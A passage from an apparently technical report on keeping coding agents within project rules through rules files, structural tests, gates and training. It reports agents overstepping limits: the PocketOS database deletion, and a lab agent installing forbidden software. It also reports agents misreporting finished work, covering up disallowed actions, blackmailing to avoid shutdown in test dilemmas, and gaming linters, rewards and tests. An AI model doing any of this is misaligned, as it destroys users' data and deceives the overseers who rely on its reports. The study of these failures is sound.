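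Canedo cites a larger difference from *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In that system, an agent first plans which functions a new feature needs and how they should connect. One version keeps this plan as text. The other turns it into programs that check whether the functions exist, connect as planned and produce the right results, and the agent runs these checks as it works.

On tasks with instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 71.8% of the tests with executable plans and 43.8% with text plans. On tasks with shorter instructions, it performed similarly with both. The comparison covered only 30 tasks, and the large difference comes from the fraction of them with long instructions. The executable plans also checked behaviour as well as architecture. Removing the architecture checks lowered the overall score from 70.7% to 66.6%, and removing the behaviour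 checks lowered it to 64.0%, but both differences are within the margin of error. The agent also wrote each plan for a single feature, whereas a team's architecture applies to all features.

Enforcement seems to help agents follow rules without making them worse at the task. It can't explain most of the loss in Constraint Decay, though, because those agents were already following the rules. A structural test would have found few violations, but a test that ran their queries against a real database could have exposed many of the errors.

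### Empty and established repositories

An agent in an established repository can copy code that already follows the architecture. The 80 tasks in Constraint Decay started from scratch, so agents had no such examples. OpenAI also started with an empty repository, but its agents soon had hundreds of thousands of lines of code to imitate.

Dente and colleagues checked whether the difficulty was limited to new programs. They took existing versions of the blogging service, which already had layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, and removed features such as comments. In 20 tasks, agents had to restore the missing features. GPT-5.2 fully succeeded in 50% or 55% of the tasks, depending on the agent program, and the other models in less than half.

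The researchers conclude that the difficulty persists in existing code. But MiniMax-M2.5 with OpenHands passed every assertion in 38.3% of these runs, compared with 8.3% when it built the whole program under all the requirements. Examples in the existing code may have helped, although restoring one feature is also less work than building everything. The researchers would have needed versions of the same repositories without layers to separate these effects.

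*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) also used matched repositories, but to study tidiness. The two versions in each pair had the same architecture and behaviour, but one had more linter violations and more complicated code. Across 660 trials, Claude Code completed tasks equally often in both. On the cleaner code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and revisited files 34% less often. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools. The result suggests that messy code makes agents do more work, but the study didn't test the effect of layers, because both versions had the same ones.

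Existing code can also contradict the architecture. Of the 184 dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian checked, at least 33 were already broken when somebody wrote them down, usually by older code. One project told agents not to import a certain Go package in its business code, which already imported it in 107 places. Such rules often describe the architecture a team wants, and an agent may copy the old code instead of following the rule. To enforce such a rule, a team needs a list of existing violations so that the check fails only on new ones.

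New violations were rare in these projects. Ghimire and Damian confirmed them in 0.29% of the commits with signs of an agent's involvement and 0.16% of the others. There were only 14 violations in total, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Most agents in established projects thus seem to follow the import rules, or at least seldom have a reason to break them. These figures don't show whether the rules made the agents' code work better.

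### Stronger models and longer projects

Weak models explain only some of the poor results in Constraint Decay. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI created its first files with GPT-5, while Dente and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2, whose score still fell from 78.2% to 48.0%. The OpenAI engineers could add missing tools and documentation whenever an agent got stuck, but the agents in the experiment worked without help.

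No one seems to have published a repeat of Constraint Decay with the stronger models that have appeared since. Wynter's study of planted defects doesn't fill this gap, because its agents repaired existing pull requests instead of building a whole program in layers.

The experiments also ended too early to show whether layers make later changes easier, which is the main benefit architects expect from them. Canedo, like Dente and colleagues, tested each program as soon as the agent had built it, and so measured the effort of creating the layers but not any effort they saved later. OpenAI and Red Hat worked on their code for months, but neither had an unlayered version for comparison. Canedo proposes having a second agent extend the first agent's program, but hasn't yet run that experiment.

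The refund service already has its layers, so its team doesn't have to ask an agent to build them. The structural test adds little work to most tasks, since the agent is told about the rule only after breaking it. The team should also let the agent run tests against a copy of the real database, because a query can follow every import rule and still return the wrong customer's orders.

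## How much can written instructions do instead?

Instead of writing a structural test, the refund team could add a line to AGENTS.md telling agents not to import the web layer into the data layer. That might be enough, since agents in the Constraint Decay experiment received their architectural rules only as text and seldom broke them.

### What a sentence can express

Besides being quick to write, an instruction can say things that a linter rule can't. The refund service bans console output because staff search for messages in the logging system. An agent that knows this reason can work out that a script for developers' own machines may print. A linter will flag the script until somebody adds an exception. The refund policy depends even more on judgment, but a few lines of prose can cover it:

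```
Customers can get a refund within 30 days of purchase. Promotions may extend
this period; docs/promotions.md lists the current ones. If a task conflicts
with the policy, ask before you change either.
```

Rules files also supply facts. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 679 rules files from GitHub and extracted 25,532 rules. They classified 64.9% of these as information about one project, such as which file holds an API key. An agent needs such facts before it writes anything, but a checker can only respond to what the agent has already written.

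A single sentence can greatly change an agent's behaviour. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI worked in projects with out-of-date rules files. The agents followed the rules file instead of the existing code in about 90% of their choices. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to correct this, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

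### How often agents follow written rules

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 60 programming tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules, and scored every rule separately. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. These results are much better than the roughly 10% predicted for 25 rules by the formula in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, but that formula may not apply to coding work.

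Some of this compliance is coincidence, because a model may do what a rule requires even without seeing the rule. Huang and colleagues therefore identified the rules that go against what models usually do, partly by running tasks without the rule and partly by judgment. All 12 models complied less often with these rules, at rates of 66.1% to 78.6%, which were on average 5.8 percentage points below their overall rates. About half of the verdicts concern such rules, so compliance with them is about 12 points lower than with the remaining rules.

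The lower rates are the relevant ones for a team that writes a rule because its agent keeps doing something else, but they are approximate. A language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when the researchers tried a different judge on a sample, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the cases that could be compared.

The researchers also spread the rules over five places where an agent receives instructions. Agents followed 83.1% of the rules in tool descriptions and 79.1% of those in project files such as CLAUDE.md. The rate was 78.6% for skills, which are instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It was 73.6% for the system prompt, which contains the product developer's general instructions, and 54.5% for the user's messages. These figures don't show which place is best, because each place held different rules. For example, every rule in the user's messages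 went against the models' habits.

In a separate pilot with nine older models, Huang and colleagues compared the places more directly by putting two contradictory style rules in different places and recording which one the agent followed. System prompts, project files and user messages tied for first, ahead of tool descriptions and skills. A rule in a project file seems to influence the agent about as much as the user's request does, so a user can't count on overriding it by asking for something else.

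An instruction that never enters the prompt has no effect. In a study by Yang, He and Zhou that Dhuri cites, agents opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs when nobody reminded them. AGENTS.md avoids this problem because the agent loads it automatically, but compliance may still decline. Dhuri also cites McMillan, who ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found that the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. The structure of the rules file had no detectable effect.

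### Do rules files help agents finish their tasks?

An agent can follow a rules file without getting better at its task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of model and agent program, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents worked on 300 bug reports from SWE-bench and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed a rules file.

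On both sets, the researchers compared giving the agent no file with giving it one that it had generated from the repository. Generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the other projects, but neither change was statistically significant. They raised costs by 20% and 23%, and these increases were significant.

The developers' own files, available only for the 12 projects, raised the success rate by 2.4% compared with no file. This could be chance, but their advantage over the generated files was statistically significant. They also made tasks more expensive. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, the average cost of a task rose from $1.15 to $1.30.

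The agents' records show that they mostly followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and explore more files, but this didn't reliably produce more correct patches. Overviews of the repository didn't help either, although agent makers recommend them. Gloaguen and colleagues advise teams to leave out generated files for now and to write down only what an agent needs and can't find in the project's README, such as unusual conventions.

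The success rate in this study is the share of patches that pass their tests. If an instruction led an agent to use the right logging system, the tests would probably not show it. The results are therefore good evidence against overviews but much weaker evidence about rules on conventions.

Other studies disagree about these effects. According to Dhuri's summary, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable difference in correctness, while Lulla and colleagues found that rules files reduced running time and output.

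### Zhang's experiment with good, bad and random rules

Zhang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from over 5,000 runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. They ran each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, three times. They kept 58 tasks that the agent solved once or twice, since rules could hardly affect tasks it always or never solved. They then tried seven kinds of rules file on these tasks.

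| Rules the agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Three files drawn at random from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Best practices chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Files from the most popular projects | 60.3% |
| Files for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Files for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| The popular files with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Original CLAUDE.md files only | 56.9% |

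Every kind of instruction file worked better than none, and random rules worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any rules about programming make the model work more carefully, regardless of their content.

The statistical evidence for this is weak. None of the seven improvements is significant by itself. The argument relies on all seven comparisons showing an improvement, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.008 if the comparisons were independent. But they all use the same 58 runs without rules, so if those runs happened to go badly, every file would look helpful.

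The study's other experiments suggest that this may have happened. When the researchers ran the tasks again without rules and averaged three attempts, the agent solved 60.3% of them. Only two of the seven kinds of rules file did better. On a smaller set of 35 tasks, the agent solved 65.7% with 18 chosen rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% without any. These results suggest that general programming advice makes little difference to a strong agent and that a team needn't spend much time polishing it, but they don't settle whether rules files help at all.

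The number of rules made little difference either. With anything from 0 to 50 rules, the average success rate stayed between 59% and 67%.

### Prohibitions and positive directions

Zhang and colleagues also removed the 18 chosen rules one at a time. The success rate fell by more than five points when they removed any of three prohibitions: don't refactor (reorganise) unrelated code, don't install new dependencies and don't modify unrelated files. It rose by more than five points when they removed any of four positive instructions: read the test files, follow the code style, handle edge cases and preserve backward compatibility. Removing any of the other 11 rules made little difference.

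Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that a prohibition takes effect only when the agent is about to go wrong, while a positive direction adds work to every task and can distract from it. They recommend writing prohibitions and being wary of positive directions.

This pattern is also fragile. It is statistically significant if the threshold for calling a rule helpful or harmful is a five-point change in success rate, but not if it is ten. The ban on refactoring had by far the largest effect, at 20 points, but even that wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The ban on new dependencies looked helpful in one test, but when it was the only rule, the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks it had previously solved. The benchmark also consists of bug fixes, which usually need only a small patch. A ban on refactoring might do harm in a project that needs restructuring.

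Agents don't seem to follow prohibitions much more reliably than requirements. In *Harness-IF*, they broke 20.8% of the rules that forbid an action or set a maximum, and 23.8% of those that require an action or set a minimum.

Still, the three prohibitions that helped are good candidates for written instructions. A linter can't identify which code is unrelated to a task, but an agent that has read the request usually can.

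### When two rules clash

A prose rule can also mean different things to different agents. Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file and preregistered the study's predictions and analysis. Four agents worked on three-step tasks in small web services for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. They worked with the rules file, with a neutral file of about the same length, and with no file. Dhuri judged the results with hidden tests.

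The table shows the share of hidden tests that passed after the last step.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with a DeepSeek model | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score because of two rules that Dhuri hadn't expected to clash. One required the service to insist on a unique key with any request that a program might send twice. If a customer's browser repeated a payment after a lost connection, for example, the service could then recognise the repeat and charge the customer only once. The other required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. The tasks didn't mention keys, and the hidden tests didn't send any.

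Three agents mostly left the keys out. Codex CLI required them even for requests unrelated to payments, so its programs failed tests that didn't supply a key. A third rule required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, and Dhuri accepts that this rule makes Codex CLI's reading defensible.

The agent's own tests passed because it had written them for the same interpretation. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. A team that relied on its reports would have missed the disagreement.

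The size of the loss probably exaggerates how much code was wrong. Each program had only about 100 lines and 5 to 12 hidden tests, so one misreading could make half the tests fail. Codex CLI's score fell in 6 of its 12 projects, and each agent worked on almost every project only once with each file. But the clash could happen in any project. To turn the rule about keys into a test, Dhuri would have had to list the requests that need a key, which would have settled the question before any agent started.

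The file also had no measurable benefit for code quality. Dhuri's checkers looked for errors that the rules forbid, such as unsafe database queries. All 31 of their findings across the agents' work were false alarms. The agents made none of these errors even without the file, so it had nothing to prevent. The file was cheap to use, adding about $0.03 to a three-step Claude Code task that cost $0.78.

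### Rules files that repeat the linter

Contradictions also occur in real rules files. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined the files of 100 popular open-source projects for six common problems. A language model flagged most of the problems, and one of the researchers checked its verdicts. The researchers confirmed contradictory instructions in 16 files. One project told agents to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and elsewhere told them to use `packages/components`. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude may pick one of two contradictory rules arbitrarily.

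The most common problem was lint leakage, the researchers' term for a file repeating rules that a linter or formatter (a program that corrects code layout) should enforce. They confirmed it in 58 files. Google's `adk-python` project, for example, told agents to indent by two spaces and keep lines under 80 characters. Its maintainers later moved these style rules into a separate skill, so agents no longer load them for every task.

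The second most common problem was length. In 42 projects the file exceeded Anthropic's recommended maximum of 200 lines, and the longest had 1,477. Of the files with confirmed contradictions, 81% were also too long.

The researchers didn't measure whether any of this makes agents perform worse, and Zhang's results with up to 50 rules suggest that a few extra lines do little harm. The better argument against lint leakage is that it leaves the team with two copies of a rule. If the team changes the linter's line limit to 100 characters but forgets to update the rules file, the agent still reads the old limit. Outdated instructions can also break working code. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those.

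Removing the line from the rules file makes sense only if a tool enforces the rule. The model that flagged the files was given only their text, not the linters' settings, so some of these projects may have had the rule only in prose. Those projects should add the rule to their linter before deleting the line.

### A rules file and a gate

Some actions are harmful enough that even a rare violation matters. In the second part of the study, Dhuri gave Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode tasks that offered a reason or an opportunity to do something forbidden, such as sending a request to an off-limits part of a service. The agents worked in a sealed environment with simulated services, and Dhuri switched off the usual prompts for a person's permission.

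For most of these tasks, Dhuri also built a gate between the agent and the service. It compared each request with a fixed list, blocked the forbidden ones and recorded them. The gate didn't use a language model, so an agent couldn't persuade it to let a request through.

Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, 3 of them without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode made all of these attempts, and the gate blocked every one.

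These results can't show how many agents would have completed a forbidden action if they had the rules file but no gate. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the file, and to try each of those setups with and without the gate. Because of an error in the script that started the runs, these agents always worked behind the gate. Even the attempts are hard to compare, because an agent that was refused learned that the gate existed, which could change what it did next.

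Only agents with the neutral file worked without the gate. In 7 of their 45 runs, a forbidden request reached the simulated service, which refused it in three of those runs. These agents had no rule against such requests, so the runs show what the gate was needed for but don't test how well a written rule would work in its place.

One result suggests that a rule can help. OpenCode used a credential it had found in the project, but hadn't been given for the task, in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. When the rules file prohibited this, OpenCode tried to use the credential only once in five runs, and the gate blocked that attempt. Since the neutral file had little effect, the wording of the rule seems to have mattered here, unlike in Zhang's experiment. But the rule was tested in only five runs of one agent.

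The gate stops only the requests on its list. Dhuri could write a complete list because the forbidden actions were part of the experiment's design.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single request to the hosting company, Railway, removed both the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

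The agent had been working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into an obstacle and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions without approval, according to Particle News' *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds*. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, but the written prohibition didn't stop the deletion. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses had to reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

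Railway eventually recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that people who deleted a project or volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it. The agent had used a different route that lacked this protection, and Railway has since changed that route so that deletions no longer take effect at once.

The fix doesn't depend on an agent reading or obeying a rule. It doesn't prevent the mistake, but it gives somebody time to undo it, which is the other remedy Norman recommends. PocketOS itself could have reduced the risk by giving the agent a credential that worked only in staging and by keeping backups out of its reach.

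The account of this incident comes largely from Crane, who blames both Cursor and Railway. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) uses system logs to describe a similar failure. An agent at a university research lab received and acknowledged a written message telling it not to install a certain tool. Six hours later, after a researcher shared an article about the tool and said "continue" in conversation, the agent installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote a registry of its existing ones. Its written guidelines told it both to ask when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. Only the operating system's permissions stopped its last step, an attempt to install software as an administrator.

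### Which rules belong in prose

Prose is the right place for facts that an agent can't easily find, the reasons behind a rule, and limits that require judgment, such as leaving unrelated code alone. It also suits a rule that the team hasn't yet tested on real work, because a badly worded line is easy to change. Each line should state where it applies, and which rule takes precedence if two might conflict. Dhuri's file, for example, could have stated that a request needs a key only if the task calls for one.

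In the refund service, the policy and the few lines that explain how to use `safedb` belong in AGENTS.md. The rules on console output and imports don't need to be there, because the linter and the structural test already enforce them, and their messages give the reason for each rule.

Agents' good behaviour so far doesn't justify relying on written instructions to prevent unsafe queries. Dhuri's agents wrote no unsafe queries even without a rules file, so a written reminder would probably add little. But a single unsafe query could expose every customer's orders, and `safedb` prevents that even if an agent behaves unusually. For the same reason, a sentence in AGENTS.md can't replace the restricted account that keeps the agent from changing live payment records.

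## When is training the model the better remedy?

Unlike instructions and constraints, training changes the model's weights, so a model that has learned to keep customers' names out of query text should do so in any project, even one with no linter or rules file.

### Two ways to train on a checker's findings

Fine-tuning on examples uses pairs of a prompt and a good answer. For each pair, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely. To teach a model to fix the problems a linter finds, a developer could pair faulty files and their linter findings with corrected versions.

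Reinforcement learning can train a model without example solutions, as long as there is a way to score the model's attempts. The model writes several solutions to the same task, a program scores each one, and training makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. A checker can supply part of the score. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), code that passes its tests but triggers serious findings from the security linter Bandit earns a lower reward than code that passes without them. The scores also have to differ between attempts, so *SecureCodeRL* gives partial credit. If only solutions that passed every test earned a point, and the model almost never wrote one, nearly every attempt would score zero and the model would learn almost nothing.

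### Fine-tuning on lint repairs

For LintEval, Deng and colleagues also tested which examples teach a model to clear linter findings. They took 1,196 programming problems from outside the benchmark and collected a working program for each, the linter's findings on it, and a version that GPT-5.2 had cleaned up. They fine-tuned small Qwen2.5-Coder models on different combinations of these. The table shows the results for the models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The reduction in findings counts only programs that still passed their tests.

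| What the model practised | 3B: still correct | 3B: fewer findings | 7B: still correct | 7B: fewer findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no fine-tuning) | 52.0% | 9.5% | 53.0% | 24.7% |
| Turning a program and its findings into the clean version | 60.4% | 85.0% | 61.2% | 76.0% |
| Writing the original program from the problem | 65.1% | 6.6% | 68.3% | 15.8% |
| Writing the clean version from the problem | 51.0% | 10.2% | 66.7% | 47.9% |

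Training the small models to fix linter findings brought them close to GPT-5.4-mini, which removed 90.4% of them. Training them to write clean code helped the 7B model much less and the 3B model hardly at all. The most successful training still relied on the linter to give the model a list of findings to fix.

But the repair training taught the models to clear findings better than to keep working code intact. After training, the 7B model changed about 50 lines per program, up from 33, and still broke almost 40% of the programs. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, the share of programs that stayed correct fell from 48.8% to 37.8%.

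### Training for secure code

Security weaknesses such as SQL injection look much the same in every project, so they are a natural target for training. Earlier attempts often made models worse at programming. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, compared their method, SecCoderX, with two older ones on three small open models. The older methods were SafeCoder, which fine-tunes on secure examples, and ProSec, which trains the model to prefer fixed code to vulnerable code. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, both lowered the average score for working code from 57% to 40% or less. A combined measure, which gives credit for working code only if it is also secure, fell from 32% to about 20%.

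SecCoderX uses reinforcement learning, with a reward from a second language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues chose this over conventional analysers because those are slow, cover a fixed list of weaknesses, and often need code that compiles. An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so the reward also penalises code much shorter than what the model wrote before training, and favours code structured similarly to that earlier version.

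The model largely kept its ability to write working code, scoring 56% after training. The share of secure answers rose from 48% to 54%, and the combined measure from 32% to 36%. That is a real improvement, but the trained model still wrote vulnerable code for nearly half of the tasks. By contrast, a type like `queryText` always prevents the one kind of vulnerability it covers.

The choice of reward matters a great deal, as Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) show in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with several security rewards, each weighted equally with the share of functional tests passed. One reward came from a static analyser and another from a model trained to score security. Their own system, FALCON, bases its reward on attacking the program with hostile inputs and checking a record of what the program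 did.

Every model's reward rose during training, but hidden-test results did not always improve with it. On those tests, 57% of the 7B model's programs were both correct and secure after training on the analyser's verdicts, 55% after training on the learned scores, and 69% after training with FALCON. When the 3B model was trained on the analyser's verdicts or the learned scores, its hidden-test results eventually fell while its rewards kept rising. The model was apparently learning to satisfy the checker instead of learning to write safer code.

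False alarms also do more harm in training than in a repository. A team can switch off a bad lint rule after one unnecessary edit, but a reward that keeps penalising correct code teaches the model to write overly defensive programs. FALCON therefore lowers the reward only when a fixed rule identifies a violation in what the program actually did.

### Blocking tokens as the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents errors without changing the model's weights. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A program called a constrainer checks whether the text so far, plus the proposed token, could still become valid code. If not, the constrainer rejects the token and tries another. The finished program cannot contain the errors that the constrainer covers.

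However, a constrainer that rejects some valid programs can make a model solve considerably fewer problems. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (June 2026) tested one that enforces TypeScript's type rules but doesn't support all of the language. Across six models and two benchmarks, models never solved significantly more problems with the constrainer than without it, and usually solved fewer. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the constrainer and 72.3% with it.

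In one coding problem, a model normally calls a function `isPalindrome` and defines it further down the file. TypeScript allows this, but the constrainer accepts only functions that already exist. After the model wrote `is`, the constrainer steered it to `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time. An ordinary type checker avoids this problem because it can run on the finished file.

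One remedy is to train the model to stay within the constrainer's limits. Biagiola and colleagues gave the model a reward of one for code that the constrainer accepted and zero otherwise. This raised Qwen-2.5-32B's HumanEval score with the constrainer to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the trained model achieved without it. For the small Gemma-2-2B, the two scores became equal, but only because the score without the constrainer fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The reward did not measure whether the code worked. The training problems also came from the benchmarks used for the final test, so the improvement might be smaller on new problems.

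The other remedy is a constrainer that accepts every valid program. Biagiola and colleagues built one for TOML, a simple format for settings files. It raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma-2-2B, but only from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The newer Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B scored 62.5% with or without it. But when the researchers forbade the optional space before an equals sign, its score fell to 1.9%.

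Few teams can use constrained decoding with a hosted model anyway. Lunghi and colleagues note that such methods need access to the model's internals.

### Honesty and how far training carries over

Some behaviour a team wants from an agent, such as honesty, is hard to enforce with any tool. Continuous integration can block a merge while a test fails, but it can't make the agent admit that it guessed a refund policy or never tried a new page. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Training is a better remedy here because honesty is desirable in every project and in situations that no rule anticipates.

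Training only works if the trained behaviour carries over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They attribute the bad behaviour of Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Good behaviour in conversation had not carried over to when the model could act.

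Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well and improved behaviour more in a separate, broader assessment. Training on cases close to the test could nearly eliminate misbehaviour in that test while leaving similar problems elsewhere.

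For coding, this suggests that rewarding an agent for honest reports in one kind of task might not make it honest in others, and that explaining why accurate reports matter could help. But none of these experiments tested reports about code. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning specification gaming when its training rewards it, as reinforcement learning on coding tasks can when the tests are weak.

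Other evidence suggests that such training can generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which coding models usually undergo.

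Lindsey is less optimistic, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A team therefore still needs to check an agent's report against the test results, even if the developer has trained the model to be honest.

### Rules that belong to one project

Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that models already know how to write secure code, and that a suitable reward gets them to use this knowledge. A model can't already know the refund service's rules, because general training can't teach it that this team uses `applog.Error` for its messages or that its data layer must not import its web layer.

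The team could fine-tune a model on these rules if it can find one it's allowed to train. Deng's experiment used 1,196 problems, which suggests that the team wouldn't need an enormous number of examples. Fine-tuning might be worthwhile for a large company that runs an open model and has thousands of files that follow the same stable conventions.

For most teams, a constraint is more practical. If the refund team replaces its logging package, it can update the lint rule and its message in minutes, whereas a fine-tuned model would still tend to use the old package until the team retrained it. The team would also have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever it switched base models. Training would only make violations less likely, so the team would still need the structural test to ensure that no forbidden import reached the shared code.

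### Will better models make constraints unnecessary?

A common objection is that the next model will stop making these mistakes. This is often true for errors of skill. In the TOML experiment, Gemma-2-2B produced invalid files about 41% of the time without a constrainer, and Qwen-2.5-32B about 10%. Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B did so only 0.2% of the time, excluding timeouts. A rule that catches only such errors loses most of its value as models improve.

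A more capable model may not fix errors that come from missing knowledge of the project. In Wynter's study, the large Fable 5.1 repaired no more of the planted defects on its own than the medium-sized Sonnet 5.5. A more capable agent may search the repository more thoroughly and infer that service code always uses the logging system. But it can't infer a rule that exists only in a colleague's head, or tell which of two conflicting patterns the team wants to keep.

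Security doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a model may be able to prevent a weakness but fail to do so when the task doesn't mention security. Le and colleagues tested coding agents on 186 tasks in existing Python projects, covering 77 kinds of weakness. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agents' changes met the benchmark's standards for functional tests and for security tests, averaged over three agent programs.

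| Model | Functional tests | Security tests | Security tests, with FALCON's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.1% | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% | 20.8% | 24.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much better than GPT-5.4 on the functional tests but hardly better on the security tests. FALCON's feedback helped every model, though most changes still failed.

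On CWEval, a set of shorter security-related tasks, the small GPT-5.4-nano wrote code that was both correct and secure in 52.9% of cases by itself and in 77.3% after up to five rounds of repair with feedback from FALCON. The second result beat Claude Opus 4.8's single attempt. Opus 4.8 might also have improved with feedback, so this doesn't show that the small model is the better choice, but it does show that adding a good check can help more than switching to a stronger model.

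Future models may close the security gap, especially if developers train them with rewards based on tests of what the code does. They would then need fewer reminders about common weaknesses. But they would still have to learn the refund service's import rule from the project, where a structural test can both document and enforce it.

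## How do agents satisfy a check without serving its purpose?

The refund team bans console output so that staff can find every message in the logging system. Its linter can only check whether service code contains a print statement. An agent can pass this check by replacing the print statement with a call to the logging system, but also by deleting the message or adding a comment that disables the rule for that line. A clean lint report is therefore a proxy, something the team can measure in place of what it wants.

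An agent that keeps editing until the linter reports nothing is working towards a proxy for code quality. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) traces this tendency to training. Developers reward models for measurable results such as passing tests, and training reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks. Many studies call the result reward hacking or cheating.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible test results can overstate how well a program works. Agents built 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. They could run tests that covered each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as real users would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only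 a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

In one run, the agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But a clean test report can also overstate a program's quality when the agent hasn't cheated, because it wrote features that work alone but fail together. The gap between the report and the program's quality therefore doesn't measure how often agents cheat.

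### The forms it takes

In the refund service, specification gaming could take these forms:

- The agent suppresses a finding with a comment, although the rule was right.
- It loosens the linter's configuration, for example by excluding the whole `service` folder.
- It casts a value to a looser type to silence the type checker.
- It edits a test to expect what the faulty code does, or deletes the test.
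- It special-cases the test, so that the code gives the right answer for the test's order and wrong answers for others.

Most of the published measurements concern tests, because coding benchmarks come with tests and seldom with a team's own lint rules.

### Misunderstanding, shortcut or intent

The same edit can be right or wrong, depending on the task and the agent's reason for making it. Suppose a test requires the service to refuse a refund 45 days after purchase, and the agent changes the test to expect a refund. The edit is correct if the task is to add a 60-day refund promotion. If the agent confused a past promotion with a current one, it misunderstood the task. If it changed the test because repairing the code was harder, it took a shortcut. If it also recognised that the team wouldn't want the change, it acted with intent.

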